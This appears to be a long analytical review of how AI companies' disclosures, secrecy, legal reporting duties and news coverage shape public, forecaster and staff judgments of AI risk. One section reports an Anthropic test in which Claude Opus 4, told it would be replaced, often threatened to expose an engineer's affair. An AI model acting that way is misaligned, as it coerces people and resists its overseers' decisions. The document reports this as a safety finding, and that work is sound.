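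Trust in a company can affect whether people believe its product is dangerous. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993) describes three experiments with invented news stories, in which an agency either responded to citizens' concerns about a risk or did not. In the first two, readers rated the risk as greater after stories of public meetings full of distrust and controversy. How an AI company handles questions about an incident could similarly change how dangerous people think its models are, even if they learn nothing new about the models.

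### Experiments with information about AI

In the most useful experiment for AI, people would see a company's safety tests, safeguards or incidents and then say how risky they think its models are. Three recent experiments come close, but none does this.

The largest effects appear in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience, meaning it could feel things. Some then read that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and others read that it did. The table shows how many in each group were opposed or supportive, and the average answer on a scale from −2 (most opposed) to +2 (most supportive), leaving out people who gave no position.

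| Respondents | Safeguards in the scenario | Opposed | Supportive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 179 AI researchers | No | 56% | 22% | −0.60 |
| 168 AI researchers | Yes | 18% | 56% | +0.54 |
| 258 members of the public | No | 60% | 21% | −0.70 |
| 260 members of the public | Yes | 30% | 48% | +0.25 |

One statement about safeguards was associated with a change of about one point on a four-point range, a large change for a sentence or two of text. This suggests that people care about safeguards when someone draws attention to them. However, these safeguards protected the AI system, not the public, and the question measured support rather than perceived risk. Respondents also had no reason to doubt the statement, since it was part of the scenario, while real readers may well doubt a company that praises its own safeguards.

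In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers showed people notices about risks while they used a chatbot. The researchers expected the notices to make users more concerned about risk, and to lower or better calibrate their trust and their belief in the chatbot's correctness. Users came to see its answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in AI chatbots did not change to match. Thirteen people described the notices in terms such as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. Information about a risk can evidently make people check a particular answer more carefully without changing their general opinion of the technology, and a few people may even find the notices reassuring.

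*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closest in what it measures. Before and after the treatment, people answered questions about how far testing can prevent harmful uses of AI and about fears of losing control of it. But the treatment was language that describes AI in human terms, so the experiment tested the effect of wording, not safety information. The case for either kind of misjudgment about AI therefore still rests on studies of other subjects.

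### Which tendency fits AI news

Receivers in the disclosure game knew when a sender had chosen to stay silent. Most people who follow AI in the news don't know when a company has left a test out of its system card, because nobody announces it. People are therefore most likely to judge silence too generously if they read the companies' documents and have some idea of what could be in them, as specialist journalists, legislators' staff and researchers do. Companies can also choose their most favourable results for these documents, as the mutual fund companies did.

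For everyone else, the missing safety work probably doesn't come to mind at all. In Enke's experiment, many people did not even assume an average value for the information they couldn't see. Forgetting about safeguards would make people too worried, while forgetting about unreleased models and unreported incidents would make them too calm. The experiments don't show which omission matters more, because that depends on how much of each kind of information is missing.

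News about incidents fits Slovic's account better, because the reader learns of a definite failure and hears little about the occasions when the safeguards held. In the example of the ten safety tests, a reader who saw both the company's four scores and the newspaper's four would estimate 60. Giving each bad score double weight would lower the estimate to about 53, a modest error. A reader who saw only the newspaper's scores would be much too low even without the extra weight.

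Selection may also push people's judgments apart. The computer in Enke's experiment chose what to show each participant based on their first guess, so people who started high tended to end too high and people who started low tended to end too low. Enke compares this to social networks that leave out stories contrary to a user's views. If AI news reaches people this way, those already worried will see mostly failures, while those already calm will see mostly successes. The average opinion could then be about right while many individuals are badly wrong, and a poll that reports only the average would miss this.

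### Experts and forecasters

Expertise does not reliably protect people from these errors, since the advertisements also misled the financial professionals in Koehler and Mercer's experiment. Professionals who forecast AI risk do have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They may know which tests a company could have run, and knowing what is missing works rather like the hint that reduced neglect by about half among Enke's participants. They can also take weeks over a judgment, whereas Enke's participants spent an average of 48 seconds on a task.

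Forecasters face a harder problem than Enke's participants did. Enke deliberately made the correction easy and warned that it is likely to be much harder outside the laboratory. His participants knew exactly how the computer selected the numbers and what range the hidden ones came from. Nobody outside an AI company knows how many tests it ran, how it chose which to publish, or how bad an unpublished result could be. A forecaster who remembers the missing evidence could still correct for it by too much or too little, and we can't learn which from a laboratory task with a known answer.

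Comparing answers may not solve this either. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke let participants see the answers of two others who had received the same selected information, and then revise their own. Most kept their original answer. Forecasters who debate their reasons at length might do better than people who only see each other's numbers, but if they all rely on the same published documents, they can agree and still share the same error.

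Forecasters also learn slowly about AI risk. A forecast about an AI catastrophe may not resolve for decades, whereas election forecasters find out within months whether their forecasts were any good. A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

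## What AI companies publish, by choice and by law

AI companies publish many documents that outsiders can use to judge risk, including system cards, risk reports, safety policies and research papers. Some of these are unflattering to the company that wrote them. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private. The common view that capabilities are public and safety work is private is therefore only roughly right.

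### Two scorecards

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities asked 100 questions about the flagship models of 13 companies, and gave each company a point for every question its disclosures answered adequately. Of the questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it and the effects of that use.

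The points are for disclosure. For example, one point depends on whether a company discloses what it does to prevent theft of a model's weights. A company could get that point by describing weak protections in enough detail, but would get nothing for excellent protections it didn't disclose.

The companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest so far, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba fell in between and averaged 36. Mistral lost 37 points in a year and OpenAI lost 14. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

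The fall in the average score exaggerates the change in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new questions and made several old ones stricter. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, while the nine companies that had taken part before averaged about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

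Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies decided to hide more. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, raises the possibility that companies release models faster than they can document them.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Most companies published evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap inflates scores, so this is a weakness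 even in the capability results, which are supposed to be the public part.

IBM's score also fits poorly with the theory of unravelling, under which a very open company should push its rivals to disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the table. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open, especially about what goes into their models. This may be because business customers can ask questions before signing a contract, while people using a free chatbot can't.

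The second scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety practices as well as openness. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the index, which came out in July, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six areas. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall grades in the last two editions and the latest grades in two of the six areas.

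| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D− | F |

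Existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that could match or exceed human abilities, got the lowest grades. Fortune (2025) reported that every company had also received a D or an F in this category in the previous edition.

Eight of the nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than they got overall, and Meta got the same grade for both. The experts evidently thought more of what companies tell the public than of how they manage risk. Secrecy could still be the main problem, because the experts could not give credit for safety work that nobody outside the companies had seen. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this, and it had to assume that official reports were truthful.

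xAI had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition but didn't for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. An outsider can't tell how much of the fall was due to worse safety and how much was due to xAI not answering the survey.

The grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with that call may reasonably discount part of the grade.

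The two scorecards can rank the same companies quite differently. Meta scored 31 for transparency and DeepSeek scored 32, but months later the institute's reviewers gave Meta a D+ and DeepSeek an F. Neither result measures how likely a company is to cause harm. The institute says its approach may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. It also thinks it probably understates the harm AI is already doing, because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

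Published promises are also weak evidence of future behaviour. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. An outsider who read only the original pledges would now underestimate the risk.

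### Capabilities that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic revealed a model it calls Model 2 in a risk report released on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. Anthropic wrote that Model 2 showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and that staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous work. The company had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it was one of the exploratory versions the company routinely trains without intending to release them.

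Outsiders could not try the model, so they had only Anthropic's description of it. That description was a month old when it appeared, because the risk report covered the period up to 15 July.

Model 2 clearly shows that AI capabilities aren't always public, but it doesn't show that companies are hiding enormous advances. Anthropic wrote that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. People who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated what it had, but by the company's account, it had no secret model far beyond anything on sale.

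Greater openness would not have settled how capable the model was, because Anthropic itself was unsure. It wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Other unreleased models have received a lot of publicity. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, describes "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic disclosed detailed results and a large gain in hacking ability before releasing the model. Anthropic also disclosed that staff using the model reported being four times as productive on average. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical capabilities in cybersecurity, so outsiders knew something alarming about Astra before they could use it.

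A company may announce one unreleased model and mention another only in a long report because it expects to sell the first. It gains from showing how powerful that model is, even when the announcement is also a warning. Model 2 was not for sale, so publicity would have brought in no customers and might have helped competitors. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, outsiders will hear most about internal models that are close to becoming products and least about those that companies use only for their own research.

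Anthropic's own policy partly limits the delay. The company issues risk reports every three to six months and has promised to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use falls within the policy's scope. That is shorter than the three to nine months Kokotajlo guessed, though the 30 days begin only once the company has made that determination. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed a deadline of this kind.

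### Safety work that companies do publish

AI companies publish some of their safety work. Anthropic published system cards for at least four groups of models in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests related to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions when the stakes are high. In *Model Cards*, Free Systems turns these documents into trading cards, covering more than 20 models from several companies, and invites readers to look for gaps in the reporting.

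These documents contain bad news as well as good. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that breaking the models' cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible, and that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed a significant safety risk at the time, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

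Anthropic's documents include bad news that Milgrom's salesman, who reveals only the most favourable facts, would have left out. But a company may admit to some faults so that readers believe the rest of what it says.

Disclosing bad news can make a reader less worried. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he found some of the new information in the company's 186-page August report rather alarming. On balance, though, the report moderately improved his view, provided that Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit to all of them. He is one unusually attentive reader, but his reaction fits the prediction that people who can't see inside a company may imagine something worse than the truth.

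Few people read a 186-page report, so the public's view also depends on what journalists choose to cover. Most coverage of the August report led with Anthropic's new rating for the risk of misalignment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Next Web considered an eleven-month gap in a biological weapons safeguard more serious. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the report's fourth section, but someone who read only the headlines would probably not have heard about it.

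Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports if the text might help people misuse a model, or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Technical employees and some external reviewers can read the full version, and the company asks the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. Readers of the public version can sometimes tell that something is missing. The contents page of one report, for example, lists a redacted appendix. Enke's participants did better after a hint about the numbers they could not see, and marking an omission may help readers in a similar way, by giving them a hint they would otherwise lack.

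### Research that stays inside

Companies also publish ordinary research papers on safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. These papers made up a larger share of the companies' research (about 15%) than of the universities' (about 12%).

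Corporate safety research increasingly concerned work done before a model's release, particularly testing the model and training it to behave well. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with problems in actual use that Strauss and colleagues consider high-stakes, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and legal liabilities. They argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down these problems, and that independent researchers lack the data to study them because the companies hold the user logs and incident reports.

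But the university figure was 6%. Universities have no chatbot to protect from bad publicity, so self-interest can't fully explain the companies' 4%. Perhaps academics neglect these subjects because they can't get the data, and companies because the results might embarrass them, but a count of papers can't distinguish between these reasons. It also can't show whether companies did the research and kept it private or never did it. The count excludes system cards, where companies report much of their testing. It was partly a keyword search of titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that discussed one of these subjects only in the body.

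Staff accounts give a better idea of what companies hold back. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 Financial Times article reporting that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. Two researchers at Anthropic described more freedom, but said some work goes unpublished because staff weigh a paper's value against the work of writing it and, in one account, against commercial and misuse risks.

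AI companies may have innocent reasons for leaving safety research unpublished, besides the time it takes to write a paper. Much of the work is engineering, and a long series of small improvements may not seem worth a paper even if together they make a model much safer. Publishing preliminary results might cause a false alarm, which would make people less likely to believe the next warning. Some researchers also worry that if a future model's training data contains many published descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, the model may be more likely to behave that way itself.

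The self-interested reasons for secrecy can leave outsiders either too worried or too calm. A company might keep a successful technique to itself to advertise itself as the safest, or to comply with stricter rules sooner than its rivals. Outsiders would then underestimate how safe that company's models are, although they might be right to worry about competitors that lack the technique. A company might also have found a safeguard that works but costs too much to use, and say nothing because publishing it would lead people to ask why it isn't in the product. Outsiders would then be too calm, since they wouldn't know that the company had declined to use it. The forum post describes these incentives as plausible but does not report any company acting on them.

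Companies may tell one another some of what they don't tell the public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information through the Frontier Model Forum about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities. The published terms do not appear to cover methods for dealing with those capabilities. The information to be shared is mostly about danger, which suggests that a rival's security team may know more than a legislator about what could go wrong.

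### What investors hear

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also publish information about AI because securities law requires it. They report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a form called an 8-K, usually within four business days. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require a filing, while for others the company must decide whether a reasonable investor would consider them important.

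Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 of these filings about AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a language model to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings with usable text. It labelled 4,952 (66.6%) positive, 1,367 (18.4%) negative and 1,121 (15.1%) neutral. Most of the filings concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships, licences and financial results, and few mentioned safety.

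The abstract describes about two thirds of the filings as overwhelmingly positive and says they avoid negative news. That is a strong description to base on sorting filings into three groups by tone. A company that honestly reports ten partnerships and one failure will also produce mostly positive filings. To show that companies are concealing bad news about AI, one would want to know how many bad events they had, or at least how positive their filings are on other subjects.

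Even if no company has hidden anything, an investor who takes these filings as a fair sample of AI's effects on business will see many opportunities and few dangers. Koehler and Mercer found the same error among people reading about mutual funds. Share prices can't correct for it, because they reflect only what investors know. Annual reports don't help much either. In 2024, 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk in theirs, but Strauss and colleagues found that such passages tend to be vague boilerplate.

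Outsiders also learn little from these filings about the developers of the most advanced models. Smaller companies made most of the filings, while Amazon made 14, Meta 12 and Microsoft 10 over almost three years. OpenAI and Anthropic made none because both were private at the time. Filings might not cover a serious incident either, because an event, particularly a near miss, can reveal a lot about AI risk but have little effect on profits.

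Companies do seem to respond to more specific rules. Since 2023, the SEC has required them to report important cybersecurity incidents under a dedicated heading of the 8-K, which has no such heading for AI. Strauss and colleagues think companies now disclose cybersecurity incidents faster and in a form that is easier to compare.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal directly with the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks. The law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

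Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The table lists the main requirements.

| Rules | What companies publish | What goes to officials | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
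|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports on models | Periodic reports on risk and incident reports | 72 hours |
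| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | The full framework, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Much of the new information goes to officials rather than the public. California exempts the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk from its public records law. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year. Outsiders will then have an official number of incidents for the first time, but won't be able to tell which company had them.

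The number may also be small because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could steal the weights of a company's most dangerous model without meeting this part of the definition. A low total would be good news about the worst outcomes, but readers could infer little from it about near misses.

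The rules are particularly loose on internal models. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from their own use of a model. The EU code asks them to describe how they have used and expect to use a model, including in developing and checking other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what companies should disclose or make public about internal deployment. The EU code also ties its model reports to models placed on the European market, so a model that stays in-house, as Model 2 has, might never need one. The Californian summaries are more likely to cover such a model, but the public won't see them.

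SB 53 gives outsiders somewhat more reason to believe what companies publish. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the Future of Life Institute's assumption that official reports are truthful a little safer. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe, as far as those concerns allow, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to change the behaviour of a company with something serious to hide.

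By the summer of 2026, companies had begun to respond to approaching American and European deadlines. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks. Some still lacked measurable danger thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. These criticisms concern the quality of the frameworks, not whether a company broke the law. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that had not. But signing was voluntary, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

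Compulsory reporting could also change how outsiders interpret a company's silence. In Dye's model, a company can stay silent without much suspicion because outsiders think it may have no evidence. Once the law obliges every large developer to assess the risk from its internal models, outsiders know that each of them has an assessment. A company that publishes nothing about its own can then no longer be presumed to have none, though it can say that it has told the authorities.

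## What the public, forecasters and company staff believe about AI risk

If private information changes how dangerous AI looks, company employees should hold different views from the public, and professional forecasters, who read the published documents closely, should perhaps fall in between. Surveys do find differences between these groups, but the public is less worried than the experts on some questions and more worried on others. The groups also differ in ways other than their access to information.

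### What the public says

Americans were more negative than positive about AI in all five of the recent, differently worded surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% said they were "more concerned than excited", 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, Pew ran the survey from 22 to 28 June 2026, and 71% of respondents expected AI to leave fewer jobs for humans over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

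Someone who worries mainly about jobs isn't misjudging a company's safeguards, because no amount of monitoring or security would save those jobs. Answers to general questions about concern are therefore weak evidence on whether secrecy misleads people.

Some polls deal more directly with the risks that safety work aims to control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human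 survival. But when respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

The figure is much lower when a poll asks what is likely instead of what is concerning. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June in which 27% said humanity would likely go extinct because of AI. Only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. People who sincerely expected extinction would presumably rank AI higher, so many of these answers may not reflect a settled belief.

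The 27% is also a share of people, not a probability. If those voters put the chance of extinction at 60% and everyone else put it at 1%, the average estimate would be about 17% and the median 1%. Comparing the 27% with an expert's estimate of 5% therefore doesn't show that the public is five times too worried.

### Public concern beside corporate disclosure

One study, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, does try to connect public worry with what companies publish. Just Capital, which studies what the public expects of large companies, surveyed 1,000 American adults online on 18 August 2026. It also checked whether 1,002 of the largest American companies disclosed anything on nine AI-related matters, such as board oversight, data protection and the prevention of harm.

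Of the adults, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Of the companies, 498 disclosed nothing on any of the nine matters. Only 10% disclosed a policy or principles that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation, and 14% disclosed one that mentioned human oversight. Board oversight was the most common disclosure, at 26%, and 119 companies disclosed only that.

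Just Capital's headline says the state of corporate disclosure "isn't helping", which suggests that companies' silence makes people worry more. The study doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare people who know what companies disclose with people who don't. Few people can have been worrying about whether a retailer has an AI policy. Most of the 1,002 companies buy AI instead of building it, though the list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The safety disclosures of those five matter far more to estimates of catastrophic risk than those of the other 997. The sample was not random, so there is no margin of error to report.

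The results for daily AI users are more useful here because these people see the capabilities at first hand. Daily users supported slowing down slightly more than everyone else did (78%). In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users and half of all Americans reported worry. Using AI evidently doesn't reassure people much. One possible reason is that users can see what a model does but not what the company does to control it. Daily users may also follow news about AI more closely.

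### How one safety finding became a headline

Most of the public learns about the companies' documents through news reports. An example is a test that Anthropic described in May 2025, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, including in 84% of the runs in which the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

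Anthropic also wrote that it had built the scenario to leave the model few options, and that the model preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision makers, when they were available. The BBC ran a headline saying that an AI system resorted to blackmail if told it would be removed, and TechCrunch ran one saying that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. Both articles explained that this happened in a test, but their headlines did not, so someone who saw only the headlines could easily have believed that a chatbot had blackmailed a real engineer.

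Such a reader would overestimate how many incidents had occurred. There was still reason for alarm, because a model that blackmails someone in a test has shown a tendency that a developer would want to remove before giving it access to real email. The headlines were wrong about the kind of evidence. A month later, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from several other developers. Until then, the bad publicity had fallen on the company that ran and published the test, which gives other companies a reason not to run such tests or publish the results.

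One story can't establish that safety findings usually turn into alarm. Systematic studies of coverage would help, but the best-known one is from 2018. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of British news about AI for the Reuters Institute and found that nearly 60% of articles centred on the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. At that time, companies' publicity shaped more of the coverage than their failures did. The study predates today's chatbots, and there is no reason to think the balance has stayed the same.

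### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public. The table combines results from two rounds in spring 2026, reported in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

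| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Year by which AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

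The public thought a major accident or attack much less likely than the experts did, but was also less hopeful about AI as a whole. These answers are compatible, because a person can expect AI to erode jobs and relationships without causing a disaster, and an expert can expect both a disaster and great benefits. But the public can't be described simply as too worried or too calm by expert standards.

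The last row may explain part of the first, because people who expect slower progress have less reason to expect a disaster. The institute asked the experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. An outsider who wrongly expects slow progress would therefore give about a fifth of the experts' estimate for rapid progress, even if they agreed about everything else. Underestimating capabilities that companies haven't announced would have the same effect.

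Capability forecasts can soon be checked against results. In the April and May round, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts'. By November, METR reported that publicly available models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, although on a new set of tasks and with only 50% success.

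The public also seems to revise its views less than experts and superforecasters do. Over about nine months, experts raised their average rating of AI's likely importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public from 7.18 to 7.25. There was plenty of news about capabilities in those months, but the public apparently missed most of it. This fits poorly with the idea that prominent announcements of new capabilities are what frighten people.

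The public's probabilities should be treated with some caution. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million with another. Phrasing may not have had such an effect on the 35% in the table, but that figure is less reliable than it looks. The institute also draws its public panel largely from people who were especially engaged in earlier research, then reweights their answers to represent the country.

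Forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same disclosure. The institute asked when American, British or European authorities would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some panellists took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and expected a restriction soon. Others argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and expected one later. Neither group had a way to tell how much the decision reflected the model's danger and how much it reflected the company's caution.

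Most of these experts are also outsiders. They know more about AI than the public does, but few can read an unredacted risk report, so the gap between their views and the public's mostly reflects differences in expertise and attention. Studying how access to internal information affects judgments of risk requires looking at the companies' own staff.

### What researchers say in private

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other firms. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and participants stayed anonymous so they could speak more freely than in public.

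Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewers also asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up that research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that companies might sell weaker versions. The study's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 made a looser prediction, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

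Participants who expected secrecy most often said that a release would help competitors, a reason given in 12 interviews. In ten, participants pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Those who expected release mostly cited money, also in ten interviews. One startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. If those who expect secrecy are right, outsiders will know less about capabilities just as that knowledge becomes more important. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 fits their prediction, but it is only one case.

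Company researchers mostly thought there was a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participant 10, a former company researcher, attributed the difference to first-hand experience of how fast models had improved and how often objections had proved false. This is the best evidence here that working inside a company changes what people believe, and it would mean that outsiders underestimate capabilities.

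But the same interviews suggest other explanations. Participants at the companies said "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, in which case their belief came before their access. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student said that people who raise these scenarios risk being mocked as "a bit of a crackpot".

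The sample is also small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have had unusually strong views. The team used an AI model to sort the interviews into categories, and a single researcher devised the themes, with nobody else checking the judgments. Sorting a couple of answers differently would change "half" to 40% or 60%.

### What staff will say in public

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers warned that AI capabilities could start to advance so quickly that people would no longer understand or control the systems they were building, according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder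 stressed in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the signers were asking for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

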